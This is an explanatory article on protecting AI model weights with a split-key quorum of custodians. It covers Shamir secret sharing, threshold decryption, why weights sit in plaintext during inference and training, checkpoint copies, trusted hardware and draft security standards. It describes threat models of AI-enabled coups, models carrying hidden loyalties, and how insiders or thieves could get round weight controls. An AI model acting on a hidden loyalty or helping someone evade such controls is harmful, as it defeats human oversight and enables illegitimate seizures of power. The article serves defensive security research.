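# Plaintext exposure of AI weights: training, fine-tuning, updates and the single unlock

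## What a quorum on encrypted weights is meant to do

A quorum on encrypted weights is a proposed safeguard against one person or office gaining sole command of a powerful AI model. Someone encrypts the file containing the model, splits the decryption key into shares, and gives them to several people or institutions, the custodians. The model can start only after a minimum number of custodians, the quorum, agree to unlock it. The proposal matters most for automated force, meaning armed drones, robots and the software that directs them, because it could let one commander do what used to take thousands of people.

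### What is in the file

A model's weights are the numbers it learned during training. To answer a question, a language model turns the text into numbers, multiplies them by the first layer of weights, and passes the result through each later layer until the last one predicts the next piece of text. The weights are scarce, unlike the software that does this arithmetic.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American policy research organization RAND, explains why a thief would want a model's weights. Training takes enormous amounts of computing, data and expertise, and the weights contain the result. The report cites a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared with less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who has the weights needs only chips to run them on and the model's architecture (the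 layout of its layers), which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the weight file itself. The developer then cannot monitor or stop their use, and nobody can recall a copy. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, arguably two, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024.

Suppose a company trained a model with one trillion parameters (used here to mean weights), and an army runs it. At 2 bytes per parameter, the file is 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a drive the size of a stick of chewing gum. Nine custodians hold shares of the key, and any five of them can unlock the file.

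### The dependence a quorum would replace

Even a dictator needs soldiers to drive the tanks and police to make the arrests, and any of them can refuse, stall or warn someone. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could seize power with AI that surpasses top human experts, treats this dependence as a check that automation could remove. If machines do the soldiers' work and obey one person, that person no longer has to persuade anyone. Partial automation could be enough, because, as Forethought points out, coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from stepping in.

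Forethought describes three dangers, which are AI systems openly loyal to a leader, AI systems with a hidden loyalty, and a few people having capabilities nobody else can use. A quorum on weights can help against open loyalty and, to some degree, exclusive access. It does nothing about a hidden loyalty, because the loyalty is in the weights themselves and five honest custodians would unlock them without knowing it was there.

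For military systems, Forethought recommends that orders either pass through several officials in the normal hierarchy or need approval from several high-ranking ones, possibly with a judicial veto. Larger changes in strategic objectives could require more approvers. It also suggests a remote off-switch. It doesn't propose encrypting the weights and splitting the key. Its closest recommendations, which concern the developer, are to require permission from multiple parties before anyone uses a model without guardrails, and to use digital fingerprints of the weights so that others can detect tampering. A split key is one possible way to enforce the kind of rule Forethought describes, but the case for the rule doesn't depend on a split key working.

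*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a survey of research questions, comes closer to the mechanism. It lists ways to give several parties joint control of a model, which it calls "shared model governance". One is to divide the parameters among the parties. Another is to encrypt the model so that decrypting its results requires every party to apply its key.

### Locking the file

Symmetric encryption uses the same key to scramble and unscramble a file. In AES, the usual standard, the longest key is 256 bits, or 32 bytes. Encrypting the example model therefore reduces the problem of guarding 2 TB to guarding 32 bytes.

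Large systems normally add a step called wrapping. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key encrypts the data key, which is then stored next to the encrypted weights. The custodians hold shares of the wrapping key instead of the data key. This is mostly a convenience, because when the custodians change, an administrator can wrap the same 32-byte data key under a new wrapping key without re-encrypting the 2 TB of weights.

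Wrapping doesn't settle who controls the model, because the last key still has to be kept somewhere. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) points out that a key kept in one well-guarded place can be lost through a single accident or betrayal, while copies in many places give thieves more chances. Shamir divides the key so that any *k* of *n* pieces can rebuild it, but any *k* − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it. The paper starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, they need 462 locks, and each scientist must carry 252 keys.

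### Splitting the key

Shamir's scheme uses the fact that *k* points determine a polynomial of degree *k* − 1, just as two points determine a straight line and three determine a parabola. The person splitting the secret picks a random polynomial of that degree whose value at zero is the secret, then gives each custodian its value at a different nonzero point.

A toy version with a threshold of three out of five shows the arithmetic. All sums are modulo 17, so only the remainder after division by 17 counts. The secret is 11, and the random polynomial is

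q(x) = 11 + 4x + 7x²

The polynomial q gives the shares 5, 13, 1, 3 and 2 at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the first three custodians meet, they can recover the secret, q(0), by computing 3·q(1) − 3·q(2) + q(3). This gives 15 − 39 + 1 = −23, which is 11 modulo 17.

If only the first two conspire, they can work out 15 − 39 = −24, which is 10 modulo 17, so they know that the secret equals 10 plus the third share. But the third share could be any number from 0 to 16, and each gives a different secret, so every secret from 0 to 16 is still possible. A faster computer wouldn't help them, because no calculation on two shares can narrow this down. A real 256-bit key needs a prime larger than 2²⁵⁶ in place of 17, but the argument is the same.

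In the 5-of-9 example, the polynomial has degree 4. If four custodians lose their shares, the other five can still unlock the model, and a thief with four shares learns nothing about the key. Shamir recommended this proportion, *n* = 2*k* − 1, for robust key management. It is less obviously right for a political check, because five custodians must refuse to block an unlock. Under 7-of-9, three refusals are enough, but losing three shares locks everyone out permanently. Requiring all nine shares gives each custodian a veto, and Shamir warned that such vetoes can paralyze a group.

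The scheme checks only the number of shares, regardless of who holds them. Shamir described a company in which each executive gets one share and the president gets three, enough to sign checks alone. A head of state who appoints five of the nine custodians has much the same power.

Splitting the key also distinguishes a quorum from ordinary licensing. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), the owner alters a network's weights so that one layer can't compute correctly without a factor from the user's credential. This controls who can run the model, but the owner alone keeps the master key behind every credential and can therefore authorize anyone.

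### Using a key without assembling it

In Shamir's example of a company, a machine reads three executives' cards, builds a temporary copy of the signing key, and destroys it afterwards. The whole key briefly exists in one place, and anyone who has tampered with the machine can keep it.

Threshold decryption closes this gap. The custodians' computers exchange messages and carry out the decryption jointly, while each share stays where it is. The parties never have to reconstruct the key, according to *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* from NIST, the US standards agency. They can also generate the key in pieces, so that nobody ever assembles it. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, invite protocols for this kind of key generation, as well as for public-key decryption and AES. The call is at an early stage, and NIST was still hosting preview talks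 in October 2026, ahead of full submissions.

Threshold decryption protects the key but does not by itself protect what the key unlocks. In their call, Brandão and Peralta allow the decrypted output to be either in the clear or still divided into shares. The size of a 2 TB file constrains this choice. AES works on 16-byte blocks, so the file contains 125 billion of them, while the call's example of a large benchmark is 256 operations. In the practical design, the custodians jointly decrypt only the wrapped data key, which is a few blocks long. An ordinary machine then uses the data key to decrypt the weights. The wrapping key stays split, but the data key and the weights are now whole on a machine that somebody controls.

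### At rest, in transit, in use

Security engineers distinguish three states of data. Data at rest is in storage, such as the encrypted weight file on a disk. Data in transit is moving between machines, for instance from the developer's data center to the army's. Data in use is being processed by a chip. Encryption protects data well in the first two states, because nobody needs to read a file while it is being stored or sent. But a chip doing ordinary arithmetic with the weights needs them in plaintext, that is, in readable form.

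RAND grades an AI developer's security by the attackers it could probably stop: amateurs at Security Level 1 (SL1), professional opportunists at SL2, and criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3. A developer at SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups, and one at SL5 should stop most of the top-priority operations by the most capable states.

The scale introduces protection for each state of data at a different level. Stored weights get best-effort encryption at SL1, and weights in transit are encrypted at SL2. At SL3, RAND asks for several people to approve sensitive interactions with the weights, so its advice already includes a quorum of some kind. Weights in use are protected only at SL4, through confidential computing, in which the processor is supposed to keep data unreadable to the machine's owner. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was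 the strategic next step, though in mid-2024 it was not ready for production. Current best practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for reaching that level.

### External and trained-in checks

A quorum on weights is an external check, enforced by keys, software or hardware around the model rather than by the model's own behavior. A trained-in check is a requirement that the model has learned to apply, for example by refusing to act on an order without proof that five officials approved it. Forethought recommends measures of both types. It wants AI systems trained to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and it wants the off-switch for autonomous weapons hard-coded so that the switch doesn't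 rely on a neural network generalizing correctly from its training.

Forethought worries that military leaders, with AI assistance, could craft justifications that lead a model to support their coup. Such justifications can't replace a missing key. A trained-in check does have the advantage of being part of the weights, so a thief who copies the file also copies the refusals. But if the weights are in plaintext, the thief can retrain the model, and Forethought notes that any fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of examples) could produce a model that acts against its original rules. An external check doesn't protect a plaintext copy outside the lock, because whoever has that copy can use it without the custodians' consent.

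### Who might try to get around it

The quorum protects well against an outside thief. A foreign intelligence service that steals the encrypted 2 TB file and four shares still cannot run the model. It would have to corrupt a fifth custodian or find a plaintext copy. RAND lists less secure additional copies among the standard ways around a strong main defense.

The operator is harder to guard against. In the example, the army runs the model on its own machines in its own guarded building. It can get the weights without breaking in if five custodians agree once to decrypt them, for an exercise or an emergency, and it then keeps the decrypted copy. Most of RAND's analysis of states assumes a foreign government stealing in secret. RAND adds that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil, and its list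 of attacks extends to military takeover. An army trying to evade its own custodians is closer to that extreme than to secret foreign theft.

A lock that a determined operator could defeat still has some value. Forethought argues that many people who might seize power are opportunists who would act only if they had an easy chance. A commander who has to ask five custodians before every start has fewer such chances.

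An insider at the developer may never need to decrypt the weights, because the company had them in plaintext before anyone encrypted them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that building a large model takes many teams, which leaves many people with access to the weights. Its first line of defense is least privilege, which means giving access only to those who need it, and only while they need it. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Forethought worries most about senior executives, who can demand whatever permissions they lack. Limiting access to a few trusted people does little to stop an executive who chooses those people.

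## Why weights must be decrypted to run, and where the readable copies sit

The custodians' lock has to come off before the model can do anything, because an accelerator (the chip, usually a GPU, that does a model's arithmetic) calculates with the weights themselves. A layer with two inputs and two outputs has four weights, arranged in a two-by-two matrix. Suppose its rows are (2, 3) and (1, 4) and the inputs are 5 and 1. The chip multiplies each row by the inputs and adds up:

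2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = 13

1 × 5 + 4 × 1 = 9

Now encrypt the four weights. In its most common modes, AES turns the key into a long stream of random-looking bits and flips every bit of the file where the stream has a 1. In four-bit binary, the weight 2 is 0010. If the stream begins 1011, the stored number is 1001, or 9. Suppose the rest of the stream turns the other three weights into 5, 13 and 14. A chip that multiplied these numbers as they stand would get

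9 × 5 + 5 × 1 = 50

13 × 5 + 14 × 1 = 79

Flipping bits in the outputs 50 and 79 doesn't recover the correct values, 13 and 9. Encryption raised the weight 2 by 7 and the weight 3 by 2, which made the first output too high by 7 × 5 + 2 × 1 = 37. To subtract that error, the chip would need the change in each weight, which depends on the weight's original bits. Flipping the highest bit, for example, adds 8 if the bit was 0 and subtracts 8 if it was 1. Working out the correction therefore amounts to decrypting the weights.

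In a real model, these errors would carry through dozens of layers, and the output would be noise. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, treats full decryption as a requirement for running a model because homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, is not yet fast enough.

### Why the plaintext stays in memory

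A language model generates one token at a time, and each new token requires another pass through the layers. *Who Needs DRAM?* (2026) gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each. The chip must read all 140 GB of weights to produce each token. Reading the weights is usually the slow part, so the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates the top speed for one user as memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. NVIDIA lists a bandwidth of 19.2 TB per second for its current Rubin GPU, so the 140 GB model could produce at most about 137 tokens per second at that bandwidth.

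A machine can't practically decrypt each weight just before using it and erase it straight afterwards, because decryption is much slower than a GPU's memory. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary server software took about 0.055 seconds to decrypt a matrix of roughly 300 MB, or a little under 6 GB per second. At that rate, the machine would take about six minutes to decrypt the 2 TB example model, and it would have to do so again for every token. Better software and more processors would help, but a Rubin GPU reads its memory more than 3,000 times as fast as that software decrypts.

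Perhaps the largest models could keep most of their weights encrypted while they run, because they use only a small fraction of them for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many alternative blocks of weights, called experts, and each token passes through only a few. The Chinese developer DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters that uses 49 billion of them per token, about 3%. *Kimi K3*, another open model, has 2.8 trillion and uses 104 billion.

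Idle experts can't stay encrypted for long, because different tokens need different experts. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) works out the effect for a layer with 256 experts where each token uses 8. The probability that a token doesn't use a given expert is 248/256. If the chip processes one token from each of 64 users together, the chance that none of them uses that expert is (248/256)⁶⁴, or about 13%, so each step reads about 87% of the experts. This assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts. Real traffic is less even, which leaves more experts idle. On the same assumption, a single user would reach 99% of the experts within 150 tokens, roughly a long paragraph.

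The serving software decrypts all the weights once and leaves them decrypted. *CLOAKLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) describes how the weights are loaded into accelerator memory when the service starts and stay there, unchanged, until it shuts down. A model that an army consults around the clock could remain in plaintext in that memory for months.

### From the encrypted file to the chip

Suppose five of the nine custodians have agreed to an unlock, and the army loads the 2 TB model onto ordinary servers without special protective hardware. The weights then pass through these places:

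| Place | Form of the weights | Who can read them | How long the copy lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight file on disk | Encrypted | Nobody without the data key | As long as anyone keeps the file |
| Key release | Still encrypted, but the data key is now readable on the server | Anyone who has both the data key and the file | Until the program erases the key |
| Host memory (the server's main memory) | Plaintext | The loading program and the server's administrators | Minutes, or until shutdown if the program keeps a cache |
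| Link from host to accelerator | Plaintext | The serving software and anyone who can observe the link | Seconds to minutes at each loading |
| Accelerator memory | Plaintext | The serving software, whoever controls it, and anyone else who can reach the memory | Until the service stops |
| Further replicas | Plaintext, one full set each | The same parties at each site | Until each replica stops |

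The key release deserves the most attention because it is the only step the custodians can influence. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend, the loading program sends a key service the encrypted data key, a fresh public key and an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which code it is running. The service checks the attestation, decrypts the data key and re-encrypts it under the public key, so that only this program can open it. In a quorum, the custodians would jointly decrypt the data key instead of the service doing so.

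With this kind of key service, an attacker doesn't need to know the key, only to have permission to use it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that anyone who can edit the service's access rules can grant themselves that permission, and they describe an intruder doing so with a stolen administrator account and one simple edit. Such an edit would defeat a quorum in which five people only click "approve" on a service run by the army's own administrators, so the custodians have to hold shares of the wrapping key itself. For especially risky models, the guide also suggests keeping the key service offline and connecting it only when someone needs to decrypt the weights. That would suit a quorum that meets only for an unlock.

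Once the data key arrives, the server decrypts the weights in host memory and sends them over the link to the accelerators. A protected system can encrypt that link, but on current GPUs the weights are still plaintext in accelerator memory, according to Jain and colleagues.

No single chip can hold the example model. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of memory, so 2 TB needs at least seven. Seven would leave only 16 GB for everything else, including the working memory a model needs for each conversation. *BOOST* (2026), a paper on faster serving, puts this working memory at 1 GB per user for long conversations with DeepSeek R1, an earlier and smaller model. Eight GPUs are a more realistic minimum. Each then holds about an eighth of the weights, so someone who can read only one chip gets an unusable fragment, while an administrator of the whole server gets all eight parts.

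An operator with many users runs several replicas of the model at once, each with a complete plaintext copy of the weights. One of NVIDIA's racks, with 72 GPUs and 20.7 TB of accelerator memory, can hold at most ten such copies. The loading software may keep more in the rack's host memory, which can be as large as 54 TB. One data key decrypts the file for all of these replicas, so the number of approvals does not limit the number of plaintext copies.

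Drones and robots put copies in more places. They can't carry a server rack, and *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) gives 7 to 8 billion parameters as the typical size for models in robots and other machines that run on one GPU. At 2 bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model is 16 GB and fits on a single chip. If the army flies a thousand drones with such a model on board, a thousand complete plaintext copies are in the air, and some will come down in places the army doesn't control.

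### What an encrypted file format protects

Zhu and colleagues have implemented the first steps described above. Their format, CryptoTensors, extends Safetensors, a file format used for many open models. A weight file consists of tensors, which are blocks of numbers like the two-by-two matrix above but far larger. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor under its own random data key and wraps all the data keys under one master key. The file stores the wrapped keys, along with rules about who may open it. A signed header stays readable, so software can find each tensor without decrypting the rest.

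When a user opens the file, the loading program verifies the signature and checks the rules that apply on the user's machine, such as whether it is an approved device. It then requests the master key from a remote key broker, which sends the key if the broker's own rules are satisfied. The program uses the master key to unwrap the data keys and decrypts each tensor the first time it is needed.

This protects the file well in storage and in transit to a user. Zhu and colleagues think a developer could even post it on a public website. They assume that the key broker is trustworthy, and they leave the protection of the broker and of key distribution to others. Their threat model covers an adversary who can copy and examine the entire file but doesn't have the keys. That includes a thief who breaks into the army's storage, but not the army itself, which is an authorized user with the master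 key after an approved unlock.

Sending out the master key is the design's weak point for a quorum, because anyone who keeps the key can open the same file again later without the quorum's approval. The custodians could instead keep the master key split and jointly unwrap the individual data keys. The largest model tested, with 32 billion parameters, would need 707 of these. The army would then never see the master key, but it could still keep the data keys or the decrypted tensors.

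Zhu and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter model in vLLM, a widely used serving program, with and without encryption. Encryption increased the loading time from 8 seconds to 112, but it barely changed the speed afterward (42.9 tokens per second, against 43.1 without it) because the weights are no longer encrypted once loaded. Both versions used 61.6 GB of accelerator memory.

Loading also creates extra plaintext copies. For a tensor of about 300 MB, memory use peaked at nearly 900 MB because the program briefly held the encrypted data, a decrypted copy and a second decrypted copy that it was passing to the model software. The program then keeps the plaintext in host memory to avoid decrypting the same tensor twice. Zhu and colleagues regard the extra copying as a shortcut in an early version and plan to remove it. Even so, an operator who wants to limit plaintext copies has to check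 what the loading program leaves in host memory as well as what is on the accelerator.

A developer can also encrypt only some of the tensors, which is faster. Encrypting a random tenth of them in an 8-billion-parameter model added about 5% to the time needed to save it. The test measured time and memory, so it is little evidence of what a thief could do with the readable nine tenths. Full encryption is safer for a quorum, and a few extra minutes of loading matter little if unlocks are rare.

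### Who is close enough to read the memory

Jain and colleagues start where CryptoTensors stops, with plaintext weights on a running accelerator. They consider a developer who rents machines in someone else's data center. The developer controls the serving software, including the operating system and drivers, but not the building, the network or the neighboring machines. Under those conditions, they identify three positions from which an outsider might read the weights:

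- another computer or virtual machine on the same infrastructure, for instance one that a different customer rents
- another customer's GPU on the same high-speed network between accelerators
- a person with physical access to the server, who could attach equipment to it

An outsider in any of these positions gets raw bytes without the serving software's record of which bytes belong to which part of the model. That record is normally fairly easy to reconstruct from the bytes, because standard software places weights in long unbroken stretches of memory, in a predictable order.

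Jain and colleagues consider serving copies an easier target than the copies in a training run. During training, the weights change continuously and sit in a few closely managed clusters. A serving copy stays the same while the service runs, and companies replicate it across many sites, often on rented machines. An attacker can therefore capture it in parts over several days and combine them. This comparison is based on how the systems work, since the experiments cover only serving. It also applies more to the weights in active memory than to training as a whole, because training runs save checkpoints to disk, and a saved checkpoint is as stable as any serving copy.

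The CloakLM defense loads a model's layers in a random rather than predictable order, scatters the weights over small, separate pages of memory, and sends meaningless traffic over the link to the accelerator. The serving software keeps a map of the pages, so the model runs as before. For two models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the share of unbroken virtual address ranges that were also unbroken in physical memory fell from over 90% to under 3%. Scattering took about 1.5 seconds per GPU, and the models ran no slower.

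Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM against a hypothetical attacker who had a copy of the accelerator's memory, the model's architecture and one correct input-output pair. The attacker could rebuild up to 11 GB of an unprotected model in about eight hours, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in the same time when CloakLM was used. In a separate simulation of someone observing the link, CloakLM reduced the accuracy of the rebuilt copy of a small two-way classifier from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than chance.

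These effects are large, but they show only that CloakLM defeats two known reconstruction techniques, one of which was limited to eight hours. A state could spend months developing a better one. The meaningless traffic delays an attacker even less. It increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to a little over eight minutes, which matters only if someone is likely to notice the copying in that time.

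Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". They assume that the host running the model is trustworthy, and say that anyone who can read the memory map or alter the serving software can defeat any defense of this kind. That assumption suits a company renting machines from a cloud provider, but it fails in the quorum example because the army runs the serving software, which holds the map.

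## Training: the developer's copy exists before the lock

In the example, the company has the model in plaintext for months before the nine custodians receive their shares. Training adjusts the weights in small steps, often hundreds of thousands. At every step, the chips read the current weights and overwrite them with new ones.

### One training step

The two-by-two layer from the previous section is large enough to show what happens. Its rows are (2, 3) and (1, 4), and the inputs 5 and 1 produce the outputs 13 and 9. This calculation, the forward pass, is the same one that a finished model performs in use. During training, the software also has targets to compare the outputs with. Suppose they are 12 and 10, so the first output is 1 too high and the second is 1 too low. The software combines the errors into a single number, the loss. A simple version is half the sum of the squared errors:

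½ × (1² + (−1)²) = 1

The backward pass then computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Here the gradient equals the error in the output times the input, which gives 5 and 1 for the first row and −5 and −1 for the second. The optimizer, the part of the software that changes the weights, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from each weight. If that multiple is 0.01, the rows become (1.95, 2.99) and (1.05, 4.01). The same inputs now produce 12.74 and 9.26, and the loss falls to about 0.55.

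The backward pass also reads the weights. To train the layer before this one, the chip needs a gradient for each input, which it gets by multiplying the errors by the weights. The gradient is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1 for the first input and 3 × 1 + 4 × (−1) = −1 for the second. Each training step therefore reads the weights in both the forward and backward passes, then overwrites them in the update. Decryption is far too slow to repeat at every step, so the weights stay in plaintext throughout training.

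A large run spreads this work over thousands of chips. Typically, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the weights, process different text, and average their gradients in an exchange called an all-reduce, so that they all make the same update. According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check each other's compliance with AI rules, all-reduce operations during training involve the weights, which are also the cluster's main final output. A training run therefore exposes plaintext in the chips' memory and, unless the hardware encrypts them, on the links between chips.

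### The training state

The optimizer needs more than the weights. Adam, a standard choice, keeps two running averages for each weight *w*: *m*, the average of its recent gradients, and *v*, the average of their squares. If *g* is the latest gradient and η the step size, the usual settings give

m ← 0.9m + 0.1g

v ← 0.999v + 0.001g²

w ← w − η × m/√v

apart from a correction for the first steps and a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Dividing by √v keeps the steps similar in size for weights with large and small gradients.

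The software also keeps the weights at two levels of precision. Chips calculate faster with 2-byte numbers, but these are too coarse for small updates. In bfloat16, a common 2-byte format, the next number above 2 is about 2.016, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 2 changes nothing. A 4-byte copy of the weights collects these small changes. For the example model with one trillion parameters, the total is:

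| Part of the training state | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for the calculations | 2 | 2 TB |
| Gradients | 2 | 2 TB |
| Weights at higher precision | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of the gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Adam's average of their squares | 4 | 4 TB |
| Total | 16 | 16 TB |

This would fill 56 Rubin GPUs, even without the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. But someone who only wants to run the model needs just one of the two sets of weights. Rounding the 4-byte set produces the same 2 TB file that the custodians later lock. The gradients and Adam's averages are needed only to continue the training exactly where it stopped.

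### Where the copies are

Chips fail during a long run, so the software regularly saves a checkpoint from which it can restart. In the example, a full checkpoint takes 12 TB, because the software can discard the gradients and recreate the 2-byte weights from the 4-byte ones. Saving one every hour for 90 days would produce 2,160 checkpoints. A developer would delete most of them to save space, but would probably keep some in case the run went wrong and had to restart from an earlier point. Each of those would contain a complete set of weights.

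By the time the custodians lock the final file, the company may also have:

- copies on which staff test the model's abilities and safety
- copies for research, for instance on how the model works internally
- backups of any of these, possibly in another building
- compressed versions, which run faster and need less memory
- copies already serving the company's own employees or its customers

Compressed versions of the weights are easy to overlook. RAND notes that models still perform decently with 4 bits per weight, which would shrink the example model to 0.5 TB. It also warns that a thief might gain dangerous capabilities from just part of a mixture-of-experts model, perhaps a quarter of the weights.

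Developers don't necessarily know where all these copies are. For its second security level (SL2), RAND assumes that researchers may have copied weights to other servers without anyone tracking them, and recommends either blocking such copies or searching for them regularly. At the third level (SL3), the developer keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers can't make their own copies. Thiergart (2025, *Security*), who co-leads the task force behind the SL5 draft standard, said in a May 2025 talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. She guessed that most frontier developers were then between SL2 and SL3. RAND rules out laptops even at SL2, so either some developers were below that level or their controls were uneven.

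Anthropic's *Risk Report* of February 2026 describes controls that stop anyone from writing weights to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. A second employee must approve requests for access to the weights, and people with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. But the protections for Anthropic's most capable models at the time explicitly did not cover "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. Anthropic says that defending against them would take more security investment than it had made.

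In 2024, RAND recommended limiting access at SL3 to 100 people who can run their own code on the weights through a connection that restricts output, 50 who can work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and 20 who can copy them. Several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security, would have to approve each full copy. The number of people with access at a particular developer could be much higher.

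### Why locking the final file leaves the others open

Encrypting the weights creates a new, unreadable file and leaves the readable one in place. A checkpoint saved the previous week, a backup in another city and a compressed version on a test server can all still be read without the key.

An older copy saved late in a training run is useful because it usually performs almost as well as the final model. Suppose the loss that more training could still remove is proportional to D^(−0.3), a plausible exponent for language models, where *D* is the amount of text processed so far. Then a checkpoint saved 99% of the way through has about 0.3% more removable loss than the final one, because 0.99^(−0.3) is about 1.003. At 90%, the difference is about 3%. Developers often shrink the step size toward the end of a run, which makes the last part of training improve the model more than this formula implies,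 but a checkpoint from the last few days would still be highly capable.

After the main run, developers train the model further to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. Someone with a checkpoint from before that stage would have to do this training themselves. But the early checkpoint has an advantage for an aspiring dictator, because it has no safety training to remove and no trained-in requirement for five officials' approval.

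The same problem would arise with a military version of a commercial model. In early 2026, Anthropic offered versions of Claude adapted for national security work, with fewer refusals, on Amazon's clouds for secret and top-secret data. The most capable was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic also sold commercially. If custodians locked such a version, the developer would still have the model it was based on and could adapt it again.

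### The chance that a copy escapes

Suppose a developer has *n* copies, and each has the same independent chance *p* of escaping at some point. One copy stays put with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one escapes is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 50 copies and a 0.5% chance of each leaking, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22%. With 10 copies it would be about 5%, and with 200 about 63%. To keep the total at 1% with 50 copies, the developer would have to reduce each copy's chance to about one in 5,000. The 0.5% is illustrative, since one or two known leaks of leading models are too few to estimate a rate.

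The formula also assumes that a separate accident or theft is needed to expose each copy. If a single stolen administrator account would open all 50, and that theft is the only danger, a 0.5% chance of the theft means a 0.5% chance of any escape, and the 22% is far too high. But a developer may also face a larger danger that affects every copy. Let *c* be the chance that an executive who can reach any copy decides to misuse one. The total becomes

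1 − (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ

If *c* is 10%, the total for 50 copies is about 30%. Deleting 49 of them lowers it to a little over 10%, but it can't go below 10% while one copy remains, because the executive needs only one. Keeping fewer copies protects well against theft and carelessness, but much less against the misuse of power that a quorum is supposed to prevent.

Some copies are also less secure than others. If 49 copies each have a 0.1% chance of escaping and one on a laptop has a 10% chance, the chance that at least one escapes is about 14%, and wiping the laptop reduces it to about 5%. Searching for poorly secured copies is therefore worthwhile, even if the developer's own leadership remains a problem.

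### Training where the developer can't look

One way to prevent the developer from misusing a plaintext copy is to never let it have one. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest that the owner may want to keep the weights confidential from the start of pretraining (the first and longest stage of training), so that even the owner can't access them directly. They make this suggestion in passing, in a guide about running models, and explicitly leave the protection of training to others.

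Such a run would use confidential computing to hide the weights from the developer, in an isolated area of hardware called a trusted execution environment (TEE). For a quorum, it might work as follows:

1. The custodians jointly generate a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt, and a matching private key that exists only in shares.
2. The chips prove through attestation that they are running a training program the custodians have approved.
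3. The program picks random starting weights inside the TEE and trains them there.
4. Before a checkpoint leaves the TEE, the program encrypts it under a new data key and wraps that key with the custodians' public key. It does the same with the finished weights.

The company would pay for the run and keep the files, but it couldn't read them.

*MGX* (2020) describes some of the machinery in its design for an accelerator that encrypts data in its external memory, proves its identity with a built-in private key, and sets up an encrypted channel to a remote user. The accelerator can train a model and return the learned weights in encrypted form. But the design protects the user from whoever controls the machine, so if the developer is the user, it can decrypt the returned weights. For decryption to require a quorum, the custodians would have to be at the other end of the channel instead.

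A chip can fail at any hour, and the software then needs to read the latest checkpoint to restart training. Either five custodians have to approve every restart, or the TEE keeps a key that can open the checkpoints for the rest of the run. The second option is much more practical, but the checkpoints are then only as safe as the hardware that holds the key, and the custodians have to make sure the hardware erases the key when training ends.

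Engineers also have to monitor training, and anything they see could leak weights. RAND warns that an engineer who can choose any loss function can use it to extract the weights. For example, the engineer could define the loss as the value of the first weight, read the result, and repeat this for every other weight. RAND proposes narrower interfaces for fine-tuning. One accepts inputs and returns the final layer's results, and another accepts gradients for the final layer and returns gradients for the inputs. Neither gives direct access to the weights, though RAND would still limit both to trusted researchers. RAND also notes that popular debugging and interpretability software needs full access to the weights, so researchers would have to give up or rebuild some of their usual tools.

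The custodians would then have to check that the finished model came from the approved program. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposed early research on ways to verify how a developer trained a model, starting with simple checks of how much computation the training used. Custodians would need to know much more, including whether any plaintext left the TEE.

Even a perfect TEE protects only the run inside it. The developer still has the training data, the code and the chips, and could repeat the run outside. That would be expensive and slow, and inspectors might be able to detect it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes software on the chips that issues certificates recording how much computation each job used. If inspectors know how many chips a developer has and that they ran almost continuously, the developer can account for all its computing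 only by showing every certificate. A hidden second training run would leave a large gap in that account, unless it used chips the inspectors didn't know about.

### Weight Enclaves and dual authorization

The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues gives a more detailed plan for protecting weights during training. It requires the most sensitive models to be developed on a network with no outside connection. All work that needs direct access to the weights, including training, fine-tuning and research on the model's internals, takes place in more isolated areas of that network called Weight Enclaves. Each enclave occupies a single building and has a physical cap on how fast data can leave. Larger transfers must go on encrypted drives.

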